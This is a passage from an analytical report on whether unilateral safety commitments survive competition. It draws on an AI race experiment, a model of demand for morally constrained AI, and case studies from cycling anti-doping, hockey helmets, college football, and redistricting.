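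Half of the 44 students were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more. Another 13 gave nothing, whatever the others did. Six roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens and then gave less, and the remaining three fitted none of these patterns. Only four students matched the others exactly, and most conditional cooperators gave somewhat less.

Fischbacher and colleagues suggested that this bias explains why contributions usually decline when people play such games repeatedly. Everyone tries to give a little less than everyone else, so the average keeps falling. Fischbacher and Gächter later confirmed in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (2009) that imperfect conditional cooperation drives the decline.

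A member who contributes regardless of the others can stop the decline. Suppose one member always gives 20 tokens, and the other three each give 80 per cent of what the rest of the group gave on average in the previous round. Their contributions settle at about 11.4 tokens each. The first member then ends each round with 21.7 tokens, slightly more than the 20 she would keep if nobody contributed. But if one of the three never contributes, the other two settle at about 7.3 tokens each, and the first member ends each round with 13.8, well below 20.

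### Leading by example in the laboratory

Van der Heijden and Moxnes tested leadership with 45 Norwegian students in nine groups of five. Each student divided 20 tokens between a clean project and a polluting one. Moving a token to the polluting project earned the student 0.2 points and reduced the earnings of each of the other four by 0.1. Each student got 8 points if nobody polluted and 4 if everyone polluted as much as possible. In every round, a randomly chosen leader decided first and the others saw her choice. The followers earned most by polluting, whatever she did.

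For the leader to break even, each follower would have had to hold back at least half a token for every token she kept out of the polluting project. Leaders had a statistically significant effect on followers, some of whom seemed to imitate the leader while others responded to fairness. In a second version of the experiment, the leader lost nothing by holding back, so even a slight influence on followers would have made a good example worthwhile, but leaders behaved as if their example did not matter.

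In *The Effect of Leadership in a Public Bad Experiment*, Moxnes and van der Heijden (2003) had twelve groups of five play ten rounds with a leader and ten without. Followers invested 13 per cent less in the polluting project when a leader set a good example. The leaders benefited from this, but they gained less than they had lost through their own restraint.

In a later experiment, van der Heijden and Moxnes varied the cost of leading. Followers responded more strongly to the same example when it cost the leader more, which fits the idea that costly actions are more convincing. But leaders set better examples when doing so was cheap. The effect of a leader's example also seemed to have a limit and may have weakened over time.

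Other results are mixed. Eisenkopf and Koelpin (2021) report that most of the studies in their meta-analysis found higher contributions and welfare with a leader. In one of these, a 2007 experiment by Güth and colleagues, one group member contributed before the others. But Yu and Kocher (2020) cite several studies in which the effect was weak or not statistically significant. *Leaders as Role Models for the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (Gächter and Renner, 2014) reports that leaders influence what followers initially believe and contribute. This influence could fade as followers see what the rest of the group does.

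Several people acting together may be able to change a group when a single leader cannot. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Damon Centola and colleagues paid members of online groups to agree with a partner on a name for a picture. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers introduced a minority who always used a different one. Minorities of about 25 per cent or more could replace the old name, while smaller ones generally failed.

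This figure does not apply to safety rules. The players only wanted to agree on a name and did not care which one. A company that adopts a costly safeguard may be worse off even when most of its rivals have adopted it too, as in the original five-firm example.

### The AI race experiment

The followers in these leadership experiments shared the benefits of the leader's restraint but were not trying to beat her. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* added a prize for winning. Of 471 people recruited online, 340 completed the experiment. Each played a company racing against one other participant. In every round, both chose whether to advance one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. They could see each other's previous choice, progress, earnings and accumulated risk.

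In each round, the players earned 1 unit each if both chose safe and 2 each if both chose unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. The winner got 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each. A player who won or tied could still lose everything. Depending on the version, that risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent for a player who had chosen unsafe in every round, and it fell in proportion to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen safe.

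Under these rules, a player could gain a lot by choosing unsafe against a safe rival. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who were always safe would tie and get 59 units each. A player who chose unsafe once would instead win by half a step. With a maximum risk of 60 per cent, that player would have a less than 7 per cent chance of losing everything and an expected payoff of about 103 units. Even with a maximum of 90 per cent, the expected payoff would be about 99. This may help explain why, from the second round on, participants chose unsafe 56 per cent of the time in both of these versions, compared with 64 per cent when the maximum risk was 10 per cent.

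Participants were more likely to choose unsafe if their rival had just done so. In the fullest version of the main analysis, a rival's unsafe choice was associated with about 1.8 times the odds of choosing unsafe, for a participant who had just chosen safe and was in an average position. That would turn a 50 per cent chance into about 65 per cent. Participants whose first choice was unsafe also tended to make more unsafe choices later, although this link was weaker.

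The evidence about falling behind is less certain than the paper's title suggests. After both players had chosen safe, each extra step a participant was ahead was associated with about 26 per cent lower odds of an unsafe choice. This association was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048) and was not significant when the analysis left out first-round choices (*p* = 0.113). When a participant had just chosen unsafe against a safe rival, the estimated odds of an unsafe choice rose slightly with the participant's lead. In a separate analysis planned in advance, neither the rival's last move nor the participant's position quite reached the 5 per cent significance threshold.

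The researchers examined the race history only after their planned comparison of risk levels showed no significant difference and participants' attitudes to gambling did not predict their choices. Another experiment would therefore need to confirm the patterns they found. The patterns also do not prove that one player's choice caused the other's, since both depend on everything that happened earlier in the race.

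The evolutionary model had four strategies. When the maximum risk was 10 per cent and higher earnings strongly influenced which strategies spread, always choosing unsafe was the most successful strategy. At 60 per cent, the most successful was to start unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90 per cent it was to start safe and then copy the rival. Always choosing safe, the strategy closest to a unilateral norm, was not the most successful at any of these risk levels.

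Unlike the participants in the experiment, a company usually has more than one competitor, and a lead of half a step rarely wins it the whole market. It must also answer to customers, employees and regulators, while the participants played anonymously for a few pounds. In the experiment, a disaster hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so participants had no reason to fear a catastrophe caused by their rival. Most importantly, participants could not announce a binding rule before the race. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to a rival's previous move, but not whether they would respond differently to a rival that had committed itself to safety.

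### Demand for AI that rules out harm

A company that restricts its AI may also change who wants to use it. Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI systems without firm moral constraints may have a competitive advantage, because they can behave well when that is useful and still take other profitable actions. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. In the paper's model, people want the constrained AI at first because others can trust it, but their use of it gradually reduces that demand.

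Users meet in random pairs, and their AI agents play a prisoner's dilemma for them. A "moral" AI can only cooperate, while an unconstrained one can also defect. Users can see which AI the other person has chosen, but not whether that person is selfish or a conditional cooperator. Conditional cooperators get an extra benefit when both sides cooperate.

In Ao and Wu's numerical example, two sides get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. The additional benefit to conditional cooperators is 3. Without moral AI, everyone defects unless at least half of users are conditional cooperators. With moral AI, some cooperation is possible whenever their share is above one sixth, because a user who chooses it no longer has to convince anyone of her good intentions.

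Suppose 40 per cent of users are conditional cooperators. The model's formulas imply that 70 per cent of these cooperators choose moral AI, while selfish users never do. Leaving aside the additional benefit, conditional cooperators earn about 1.31 on average and selfish users 2.12. Both groups earn more than the 1 they would get without moral AI, but selfish users gain more because they can exploit people whose AI cannot defect.

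Ao and Wu assume that whichever type earns more becomes more common over time. The share of conditional cooperators therefore falls towards one sixth, and demand for moral AI falls to zero. If users can see each other's choice of AI only 80 per cent of the time, demand disappears sooner, when the share reaches about 21 per cent. If the constraint occasionally fails, demand lasts longer because users sometimes get a chance to defect, but the share of conditional cooperators falls further.

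The outcome can change if people can refuse to deal with each other. In one equilibrium, everyone chooses moral AI and refuses to interact with anyone who uses an unconstrained system. Selfish users then need moral AI to do business, and they no longer earn more than conditional cooperators. A firm that keeps its own safety rule could put similar pressure on other firms by refusing to work with those that don't follow the rule. However, the model also has equilibria in which selfish users keep their advantage even though people can refuse to deal with them.

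The model covers users and leaves out the race between developers. In it, both kinds of AI are free and differ only in whether they can defect. Its result also depends on the constraint exposing the user to exploitation. An AI negotiator that never deceives the other side could expose its user in this way, but an AI that refuses to help build biological weapons would not expose most of its customers, so they would have no reason in the model to switch to a less restricted one.

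## What happened when sports teams and leagues bound themselves?

Sports teams risk races, titles and sponsors against the same rivals every season, whereas participants in the AI race experiment risked a few pounds against a stranger. Sports records often show what a team lost by adopting a stricter rule and what its rivals did next.

### Stricter anti-doping rules in cycling

In 2007, after the Operación Puerto doping scandal, seven professional cycling teams founded the Movement for Credible Cycling (MPCC). Roger Legeay managed one of the teams and later became the movement's president. In *Everyone should be active in the fight against doping*, he recalls that the teams wanted to keep riders under investigation for doping out of races and to stop teams hiring anyone suspended for more than six months. The movement's rules were stricter than those of the International Cycling Union (UCI),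 which governs the sport, and the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which sets common anti-doping rules for international sport.

The most contentious rule concerned cortisol, a hormone that helps the body cope with stress. Corticosteroids, a group of anti-inflammatory drugs, can suppress the body's production of it. According to MPCC (2015), a rider with unusually low cortisol had to rest for at least eight more days and could race again only when the level was back to normal. A low reading did not prove that the rider had broken an anti-doping rule, because WADA allowed some uses of corticosteroids. The MPCC later reported that seven endocrinologists agreed that corticosteroids improve performance and that very low cortisol endangers a rider's health during periods of high stress.

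The rule rarely put a team at a disadvantage. From 2009 to June 2015, the MPCC counted only seven low results in more than 1,300 tests. But eight days' rest would rule a rider out of a three-week race such as the Tour de France, and a team that got the result just before the start could not send a substitute.

Three teams faced this problem in 2015. LottoNL-Jumbo withdrew George Bennett from the Giro d'Italia for low cortisol, as the rule required. The team then asked the MPCC to excuse it from cortisol tests at its next races, and left when the board refused. Bennett later showed that the low result came from asthma medicine he had permission to use, as Cyclingnews' *MPCC stands by cortisol tests, rules will allow substitute riders in 2016* reports. Bardiani-CSF raced its rider in the Giro despite a low result, and also left the MPCC. In July Astana let Lars Boom start the Tour with low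 cortisol, and he fell ill and dropped out before the tenth stage. Letting him start broke no UCI or WADA rule, according to Cycling Weekly's *Astana ejected from MPCC over doping issues* (2015), but the MPCC suspended the team and later expelled it.

Two more teams left that year over other rules. Southeast quit when the rules required it to suspend itself after a series of doping cases. Lampre-Merida quit because it wanted Diego Ulissi back after a nine-month ban. *The MPCC Exodus* (2016), an account of the departures by the blogger The Inner Ring, concluded that many teams had joined for political cover and left as soon as they had to apply the rules to themselves.

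One team did apply the MPCC's rules when it had a lot to lose. In 2013 Ag2r suspended itself after several doping cases and missed the Dauphiné, an important race in its home region shortly before the Tour. The race was compulsory under UCI rules, so Ag2r could also have been fined for missing it, but cycling's professional council waived the fine. Katusha faced a similar choice in 2016, after two doping cases for which the UCI had decided not to suspend it. It left the MPCC, arguing that suspending itself would break the UCI's rule on compulsory races. The Inner Ring found this unconvincing, since Ag2r had already suspended itself without being fined.

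Teams outside the MPCC could race riders whom a member would have had to rest. Team Sky, one of the strongest teams, said it had not joined because the MPCC would not adopt a zero-tolerance policy like its own. The Inner Ring pointed out that this did not explain why Team Sky would object to cortisol checks.

MPCC membership among the top teams has not recovered. After LottoNL-Jumbo left, nine teams in the WorldTour, the sport's highest division, were still members, and Astana's expulsion reduced the number to eight. By December 2026, seven of the 18 WorldTour teams were members. Velo 101's *Dopage : les « zones grises » dans le viseur du MPCC* (2026) lists UAE Team Emirates-XRG and Visma-Lease a Bike (formerly LottoNL-Jumbo) among the non-members.

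Yet many of the movement's ideas spread. The UCI copied its ban on injections and, in 2015, its principle that a team with several doping cases must stop racing. From January 2022 WADA prohibited all injections of glucocorticoids, the type of corticosteroid at issue, during competition. USADA's *Athlete Advisory* explained that this included injections into joints, which WADA had previously allowed. In 2024 WADA banned tramadol, an opioid painkiller that Legeay says the MPCC had warned it about in 2012. WADA's rules do not include the cortisol rule. They prohibit substances and ways of taking them, whereas the MPCC rested any rider with low cortisol, whatever the cause.

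It is hard to establish how much of this the MPCC caused. The Inner Ring compares it to a think tank whose proposals the authorities adopted, but says the ban on injections might eventually have come without it. An independent commission on doping in cycling had also called for stricter rules on corticosteroids. The MPCC's predictions were not always reliable. In October 2015, it announced that WADA would ban tramadol from the following January, but the ban came eight years after that date.

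The spread of its rules also gave members a reason to leave. Orica-GreenEdge, which was not facing a doping case, left in 2016 because most of the original rules applied to everyone by then. According to Legeay, Red Bull-Bora-Hansgrohe gave the same reason in 2025.

The MPCC has signed up a much larger share of teams in cycling's second division. Sixteen of the 17 teams there were members in 2025, and the MPCC puts the figure for 2026 at 13 of 16. Top teams enter the Tour automatically, but second-division teams usually need an invitation, which the Tour's organiser, ASO, gives only to MPCC members. This policy is the most obvious reason for the gap between the divisions, though they also differ in money and ambition.

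Another figure the movement cites is weaker evidence. MPCC (2025) celebrated members receiving 193 of the season's 205 WorldTour wildcards, or 94 per cent. But 94 per cent of second-division teams were members, so organisers who ignored membership could have produced the same result.

### The British Olympic ban and the common code

WADA was slow to act on tramadol. The UCI's president, Brian Cookson, said in 2015 that he would like the drug banned but, after a recent legal defeat, feared that riders' lawyers would challenge any rule stricter than WADA's.

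For about twenty years, the British Olympic Association (BOA) barred athletes guilty of doping from all future British Olympic teams. The ban applied to offences that carried a suspension of more than six months, as Solicitors Journal's *Sports law* explains. Britain therefore gave up athletes who had served their suspensions and might have won medals, while other countries could still select theirs.

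WADA challenged this rule. The BOA had signed WADA's Code, which has set common penalties for doping since 2004. In October 2011 the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which settles disputes between sports bodies, ruled against an International Olympic Committee eligibility rule because it added to the Code's penalties. WADA then declared the British rule non-compliant for the same reason, and the BOA appealed.

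The British rule was worded as a condition for selection, but the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *Arbitration BOA / WADA* (2012) held that it was really a doping sanction, which the Code did not permit the BOA to add. The full award, the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS 2011/A/2658 British Olympic Association (BOA) v. World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA)* (2012), describes the Code as a contract that binds its signatories. The BOA dropped its ban in May 2012 and that July selected two athletes with past doping bans for the London Games, one in athletics and one in road cycling.

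The rule had survived two decades of competition and ended because of an agreement that its author had signed. A shared rule can set only a minimum, which lets members do more, or it can set a maximum as well. For example, if a code sets a two-year suspension as the minimum for an offence, a country can add a lifetime Olympic ban, but if two years is the agreed penalty, adding to it breaks the agreement as much as reducing it would.

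There is a good argument for the ceiling on penalties. *Harmonization of Doping Sanctions* (2012), a post on the blog The Least Thing that welcomed the ruling, quotes WADA's case for a single set of rules worldwide. Without one, two athletes who commit the same offence can face very different penalties because of their nationality. The disadvantage is that nobody can try a tougher penalty alone for others to copy.

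The UCI eventually got round the ceiling on tramadol by banning the drug in competition under its medical rules, before WADA had prohibited it. It disqualified the Colombian rider Nairo Quintana from the 2022 Tour after two of his blood samples showed that he had taken tramadol. He appealed, but the Court of Arbitration for Sport (2022) upheld the decision because the ban protected riders' health and was therefore within the UCI's power. The penalty was milder than a doping sanction. A first offence did not bring a suspension, and UCI (2022) stated that Quintana could continue competing.

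### Helmets in ice hockey

No common code stopped ice hockey players from wearing helmets, but for decades hardly any did. Schelling began with this puzzle. EconPort, a teaching site for economics, quotes one player as saying, "I don't because the other guys don't." He added that if the league required helmets, everyone would wear one and nobody would mind. A 2005 column in the Taipei Times says that players almost always favoured such a rule in secret ballots, though it gives no figures.

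Many hockey players thought that wearing a helmet put them at a small disadvantage against bareheaded opponents, but some did not want a rule requiring helmets either. The Leafs Nation's *NHLers Oppose Mandatory Helmet Rule* recounts that Doug Wilson of the Chicago Blackhawks wore a helmet after several concussions but took it off as soon as he could because he thought he played better without it.

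Helmets spread widely in the National Hockey League (NHL) before anyone had to wear them. Almost no players wore one in the mid-1960s. By the 1978–79 season, only about 30 per cent went without, according to The Hockey News. Each new wearer made helmets look less odd.

The NHL then made helmets compulsory for anyone who entered the league after 1 June 1979. Players who had signed their first professional contract earlier could play without one if they signed a waiver. Many did, and the league's list of them for the first season filled three pages, according to Hockey Blog In Canada's *A No-Bucket List* (2015). Their number fell as they retired or changed their minds. In 1992–93 only five players, including Wilson, played the whole season without a helmet, according to Puck Junk's *Greg Smyth Was One of Hockey’s Last Helmetless Players* (2018). Greg Smyth, who entered the league well after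 1979, also played without one briefly that season, after the NHL had relaxed the rule.

The exemption probably made the rule easier to introduce, since the players most attached to playing without helmets did not have to change, but it left some players unprotected for more than a decade. Wise and Scott's model of helmet use in the NHL includes both the influence of other players and the league's requirement. The 30 per cent figure suggests that players' influence on one another accounted for much of the helmet use before 1979. The rule made newcomers wear helmets even if other players' example had not persuaded them.

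### Tackling and kickoffs in college football

Dartmouth College ended full tackling in its American football practices in 2010. A team can adopt such a rule alone, because its practices do not involve its opponents. But its players may tackle badly in games against teams that have practised tackling more. A fair test would compare Dartmouth's injuries and results with those of similar teams that still tackled in practice. A few good seasons would be weak evidence that the rule works, since results also depend on recruits, coaches and opponents.

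The Ivy League, the group of eight private universities that includes Dartmouth, ended full-contact hitting in practice in 2016. Dartmouth had acted first, so the others may have learned from it, but the timing is equally consistent with all eight responding to growing alarm about concussions. Once the whole league had the rule, Dartmouth was no longer at any disadvantage against its main rivals.

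In the same year the league changed its kickoffs, and the results of that change are much better documented. At a kickoff, one team kicks the ball downfield and the two sides run towards each other at full speed. Kickoffs made up 6 per cent of plays but 21 per cent of concussions, according to Athletic Business' *New Rule Leads to Fewer Concussions in Ivy League* (2018). In a touchback, the ball reaches the end zone behind the receiving team, nobody runs it back, and play restarts from a fixed line. This avoids most of the collisions.

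The league moved the kickoff from the 35-yard line to the 40, so that more kicks would reach the end zone. It also moved the restart after a touchback from the 25-yard line to the 20, so that kicking deep gave away less ground. A single team could not have done this, because both sides play on the same field. The league itself needed permission from the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which approved the change as an experiment.

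Touchbacks rose from about 18 per cent of kickoffs to 48 per cent. Penn Medicine, whose university took part in the research, gives these average concussion rates for the seasons from 2013 to 2017:

| Concussions per 1,000 plays | Before the change | After the change | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kickoffs | 10.93 | 2.04 | 8.89 |
| Other plays | 2.56 | 1.18 | 1.38 |

Douglas Wiebe, who led the study, told CNN (2018) that the rate had fallen by about 69 per cent. The kickoff rate itself fell by 81 per cent. Wiebe seems to have subtracted the fall on other plays (1.38) from the fall on kickoffs (8.89), which leaves 7.51, or 69 per cent of the original kickoff rate.

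This subtraction may still give the kickoff rule too much credit. Concussions on other plays fell by more than half, perhaps partly because full-contact practice ended. Radiology Business' *Ivy League rule changes associated with fewer concussions during college football games* mentions that change as a limitation of the study. If the same causes had also cut kickoff concussions by more than half, the rate would have dropped to about 5 without any new kickoff rule, and the rule would account only for the further fall from 5 to 2.

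The rates also rest on few concussions. The study counted 159 in 68,479 plays. If kickoffs remained about 6 per cent of plays, the rate after the change is based on only three or four concussions in two seasons. The Ivy League (2018) announced that its policies had "directly led to a decrease in concussions", but the researchers wrote only that the rule was associated with one. Still, one would expect a large fall when far fewer kickoffs end in a collision.

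According to Penn Medicine, the Ivy League experiment's early results influenced the NCAA to introduce a new kickoff rule for all levels of college football in 2018. The rule let a receiving team signal that it would catch the ball without running, and treated a catch made this way inside the team's own 25-yard line as a touchback. The NCAA did not adopt the Ivy League's lines.

### Miami's self-imposed penalty

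The NCAA also punishes universities that break its rules, and some universities punish themselves first. The NCAA sets the rules in these cases, so only the penalty is voluntary. The University of Miami is a well-documented example.

In 2009 Miami reported that its staff had made improper calls and sent improper texts. The investigation grew in 2011, when Nevin Shapiro, a supporter of the football team who was in prison for fraud, contacted the NCAA. Before the NCAA reached a decision, Miami restricted its own recruiting and barred its football team from two seasons of bowl games, the prestigious postseason games that successful college teams are invited to play. According to CBS News, the team missed two bowl games, a conference championship game and more than 30 practices.

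Miami's rivals gave up nothing in return, and another team could take its place in the championship game. Any benefit to Miami had to come from the NCAA. In October 2013 the NCAA took away nine scholarships over three years but did not add a ban from post-season play. Its report acknowledged and accepted the "extensive and significant" penalties Miami had imposed on itself, according to *Miami will lose scholarships but no postseason ban*.

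The timing was favourable for Miami too. Its team had finished the 2012 season with seven wins and five defeats. When the decision came, it had won all six games of the new season and was ranked seventh in the country. By punishing itself early, Miami had taken the penalty in a middling season instead of a promising one. A voluntary penalty can therefore do a team less harm than the same penalty imposed later, though this does not prove that Miami planned it that way.

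Universities could not count on such credit for penalizing themselves. UNC (2012) announced that the NCAA had added a post-season ban to the penalties the University of North Carolina had imposed on itself. The University of Mississippi reported that the NCAA accepted its self-imposed sanctions and added a post-season ban for 2018. The NCAA committee also rejected Mississippi's position on most of the contested allegations, so the three cases do not show how much credit a given self-imposed penalty earns.

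### What leagues and regulators supplied

Most clearly, a league could make a rule burden all its teams equally. In an Ivy League game, the new kickoff line applied to both teams, but a member of the MPCC had to rest a rider while its rivals raced theirs.

Leagues could also make it harder to leave. A cycling team in the top division could quit the MPCC and still ride the Tour, whereas a hockey player who entered the NHL in the 1980s had to wear a helmet to play there. ASO's wildcard policy falls in between, since membership is voluntary but second-division teams that refuse it are put at a disadvantage. This may explain why the same cortisol rule drove away some of the strongest teams while nearly all the weaker ones accepted it.

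Sometimes the authority could reduce the disadvantage of following a voluntary rule. In October 2015 cycling's professional council agreed to let teams replace a rider who had an abnormally low cortisol level at the start of a three-week race, so a team that obeyed the MPCC would no longer have to race a rider short. If the council had decided this a year earlier, LottoNL-Jumbo could have replaced Bennett at the Giro. The team did not rejoin the MPCC after the change, so a disadvantage that drives a member out may have lasting effects even after it is removed.

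Teams and organizations with stricter rules also needed permission from an authority, even where no rival had objected. Ag2r needed the council to waive a fine, the Ivy League needed the NCAA to approve its experiment, and the BOA needed an exception that WADA would not give.

A league can also gather enough evidence to persuade others. The eight Ivy League teams recorded 159 concussions on the plays studied over five seasons, or about four per team each season. At that rate, a single team could have halved its concussions without being able to tell the improvement from luck.

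## What happened when parties and states restrained themselves?

The Ivy League could move the kickoff line for all eight of its teams at once, but nobody has banned gerrymandering in every American state. Gerrymandering means drawing the lines of congressional districts, each of which elects one member of the House of Representatives, so that a party's votes win more seats. A party can often do this in the states it controls. If it stops in one state, its rival can continue in another, and both states' seats count towards the same House majority. According to The Downballot's *Trump's redistricting wars are not over yet*, an analysis sympathetic to the Democrats, Republicans have repeatedly blocked attempts in Congress to ban gerrymandering nationwide.

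### California's commission

California, which has more House seats than any other state, gave up gerrymandering unilaterally. In 2008 its voters created an independent Citizens Redistricting Commission to draw the state legislature's districts, and in 2010 they put it in charge of congressional districts too. The commission has five members from each of the two largest parties and four who belong to neither. The Democrats, who controlled the legislature, lost the power to draw the lines in their favour.

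California's redistricting commission was a unilateral norm for the state, but voters had imposed it on both parties. In the replies printed with *Argument in Favor of Proposition 50* in the California Secretary of State's official voter guide, opponents of the measure claim that the Democratic Party and special interests spent millions trying to stop the reform. They also say that the California Republican Party later sued to overturn the commission's maps and lost.

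California also shared with the other states a looser norm of redrawing districts once a decade, after the census. From 1970 to the summer of 2025, only two states redrew their congressional maps between censuses for partisan advantage.

### Texas and Proposition 50

In 2025 President Donald Trump urged Texas Republicans to break with that custom. His party had won the House by only 220 seats to 215, and he expected a difficult election in 2026. Texas had elected 25 Republicans and 13 Democrats, and the new map was meant to raise the Republican total to 30.

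On 11 August 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, wrote to Trump offering to drop his plans for a new map if other states dropped theirs. Texas went ahead, and its governor signed the new map on 29 August. Newsom's threat was weaker because he couldn't carry it out himself. The commission's powers were in the state constitution, which made California's restraint hard to abandon but also made its retaliation slow and uncertain. Only another statewide vote could set the commission's map aside, and Texas could finish before anyone knew how Californians would vote.

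On 4 November, about 64 per cent of voters approved Proposition 50, which replaced the commission's congressional map with one that the legislature had drawn to win five Republican-held seats. According to the California Secretary of State's *Official Title and Summary*, the new map would apply through 2030 and the commission would resume its work in 2031.

Supporters argued that California "can't unilaterally disarm". They called the new map a temporary and proportionate answer to Texas, and the measure also endorsed independent commissions for the whole country. Members of California's own commission, past and current, disagreed about whether to keep the commission's maps. Three members of the first commission signed the case against the measure, writing that more gerrymandering would only make the conflict worse. They also doubted that politicians would give up the power to draw maps on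 time. A member of the current commission signed a statement in favour.

Claremont McKenna College (2025) lists among the opponents Arnold Schwarzenegger, who was governor when voters created the commission, and the state Republican Party, which had once sued over the commission's maps. Both parties had now opposed the commission when they lost seats because of it and defended it, or at least its maps, when the other side did.

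Much of the disagreement was about what the commission was for. Suppose two states have 50 seats each, and fair maps would give each party 25 seats in each state, or 50 overall. If Republicans redraw one state to win 30 of its seats, they lead by 55 to 45. If Democrats do the same in the other state, the total returns to 50 each, but the weaker party in each state now holds 20 seats instead of 25. Retaliation restores the balance in the House but leaves more voters in districts drawn against them. Voters could therefore support Proposition 50 if they wanted the commission to produce a fair House, or oppose it if they wanted the commission to give Californians fair districts.

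California's rule partly held. The commission still draws the state legislature's districts, but it lost some of its authority over congressional maps the first time a rival put it under serious pressure.

### Other states and the courts

Missouri and North Carolina soon followed Texas. Ohio, whose own law required a new map, adopted one that favoured Republicans more than before. In April 2026 the Supreme Court decided *Louisiana v. Callais*, which made it harder to challenge maps under the Voting Rights Act, the 1965 law against racial discrimination in elections. Florida, Tennessee, Louisiana and Alabama then redrew their maps. By the election, Republicans hoped for up to five extra seats in Texas, four in Florida, two in Ohio and one each in several other states, according to Boston 25 News' *Trump-backed Republican redistricting sought a midterm edge. It didn't work*.

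Several other states had commissions, procedural rules or reluctant politicians that stood in the way of a new map.

| State | Party that stood to gain | What stood in the way | Position after the November 2026 election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | Democrats | Bipartisan commission | Voters approved a way round it, but the state's highest court annulled the vote |
| Colorado | Democrats | Independent commission | The state's highest court blocked measures to bypass it |
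| New York | Democrats | Independent commission | The legislature had passed an amendment once and had to pass it again before a 2027 referendum |
| Maryland | Democrats | President of the state Senate | He changed his mind, and voters approved an amendment allowing a new map for 2028 |
| Indiana | Republicans | Republican state senators | No new map |
| South Carolina | Republicans | Republican state senators | No new map |
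| Missouri | Republicans | Petition for a referendum | Voters rejected the new map |

The courts in Virginia and Colorado ruled on procedural grounds and did not decide whether answering one gerrymander with another was fair. Virginia's constitution requires the legislature to pass an amendment twice, with an election in between, and the judges held four to three that the first vote came too late because early voting in that election had already begun. Colorado's judges found that the proposed measures broke a rule limiting each measure to a single subject. The commissions survived in both states because they were hard to change, and a simple vote of the legislature might have been enough to end them if the law had allowed it.

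In Indiana, restraint depended on individual politicians. Trump threatened to support challengers to Republicans who opposed a new map, but 21 Republican state senators joined all ten Democrats in rejecting it in December 2025. Five of those Republicans then lost their primaries. Their restraint may have encouraged Democrats in Illinois to show some too. The governor had said that Illinois was watching Indiana before deciding whether to redraw its own map, and Illinois did not redraw it. However, leaders of the Illinois legislature had been sceptical of redrawing from the start, so Indiana's decision may have made no difference.

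Maryland's Senate president, Bill Ferguson, also resisted his own party. He refused to hold a vote on a new map in early 2026, partly because he feared that a court would strike it down and leave the Democrats worse off. After *Callais*, as Republican states across the South began to redraw districts with black majorities, he agreed to change the state constitution. The new Republican maps meant that keeping Maryland's old map would put his party at a greater disadvantage.

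The Democrats won the 2026 election easily, with at least 257 seats. They won most of the seats Republicans had redrawn to take from them, although Trump would have carried all but one of the new districts with more than 54 per cent of the vote in 2024. In California, Democrats won all five seats they had targeted, according to The Pulse of NH's *Who won the redistricting war?* In such a good year, they might have won some of these under the commission's map too.

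Commentators asked whether the Republican maps had been "dummymanders", gerrymanders that help the other party. CBS News' *Did Republican efforts to redistrict the House turn into a dummymander?* counted the Texas map as one because Democrats went from 13 seats to 14. But the old Texas map might have given Democrats even more seats in the same election. *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?* (Rakich, 2026) made that comparison for the whole country and concluded that Republicans won several more seats than they would have under the 2024 maps. The New York Times put the gain at four to seven seats.

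Breaking the custom brought Republicans seats, but too few to keep the House. Retaliation limited their advantage without removing it. Trump would have carried 230 districts under the 2024 maps and 234 under the 2026 maps, by The Downballot's count.

The dispute may now cool because both parties have seen how little a gerrymander can do against a large swing in votes. The political scientist Mark Jones says in Lee's *What Democrats' Sweeping Midterm Wins Could Mean for the Redistricting Battle* that he does not expect a contest like the one in 2025 to recur in 2027. New Jersey's Democratic governor dropped the idea of a new map after the election. The Downballot argues that Democrats should continue because they cannot count on a landslide every time, and estimates that they could target up to a dozen states before 2028, while Republicans could target at most ten. Nobody has restored the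 old custom of waiting for the census before redrawing maps, and California's commission will not draw another congressional map until 2031.

### The People's Pledge

In January 2012 Scott Brown, the Republican senator from Massachusetts, and Elizabeth Warren, his Democratic challenger, agreed to a "People's Pledge". Both said they wanted to keep advertising by outside groups out of their Senate race. They could not forbid it, because such groups have a legal right to spend their own money. As Dooling explained during the campaign, the pledge therefore required the candidate who benefited from an advertisement to pay a penalty. If a group bought television, radio or online advertising for Brown or against Warren, Brown's campaign had to give half the cost to a charity of Warren's choice. Warren's campaign had the same obligation when advertising helped her.

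The pledge was a conditional commitment, since neither candidate would have signed it alone. It also had a specific penalty, which Anthropic's policy lacks. If a group spent $100,000 on an advertisement for Brown, his campaign owed $50,000. The group would still help him if its advertisement was worth more to him than $50,000 of his own advertising. American law made that less likely, because it gives candidates the lowest broadcasting rates in the weeks before an election, while outside groups usually pay more for the same airtime. A friendly group would also know that it was sending money from Brown's donors to his opponent's favourite charity.

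Two groups advertised for Brown several months before the election. He paid both times, and then the outside advertising stopped, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Mass. Senate race*. Paying while the sums were small probably helped convince other groups that he would pay again.

Common Cause, which campaigns for limits on money in politics, compared the race with three other competitive Senate races that year, in Virginia, Wisconsin and Ohio. Outside spending made up 9 per cent of the total in Massachusetts and an average of 57 per cent in the other three states. Bierman (2012) reported that by August outside groups had spent more than $90 million in 16 states with Senate races, but very little in Massachusetts.

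The comparison probably exaggerates the pledge's effect somewhat. Common Cause wanted other candidates to copy the pledge, and three races are a small sample. Both Massachusetts candidates also had millions of dollars of their own to spend, which lowers outside groups' share of spending even if those groups spend as much as usual. The pledge didn't cover methods such as mail and canvassing, so groups could have moved some of their money there. Still, it is hard to explain otherwise why outside groups largely avoided advertising in one of the closest Senate races in the country.

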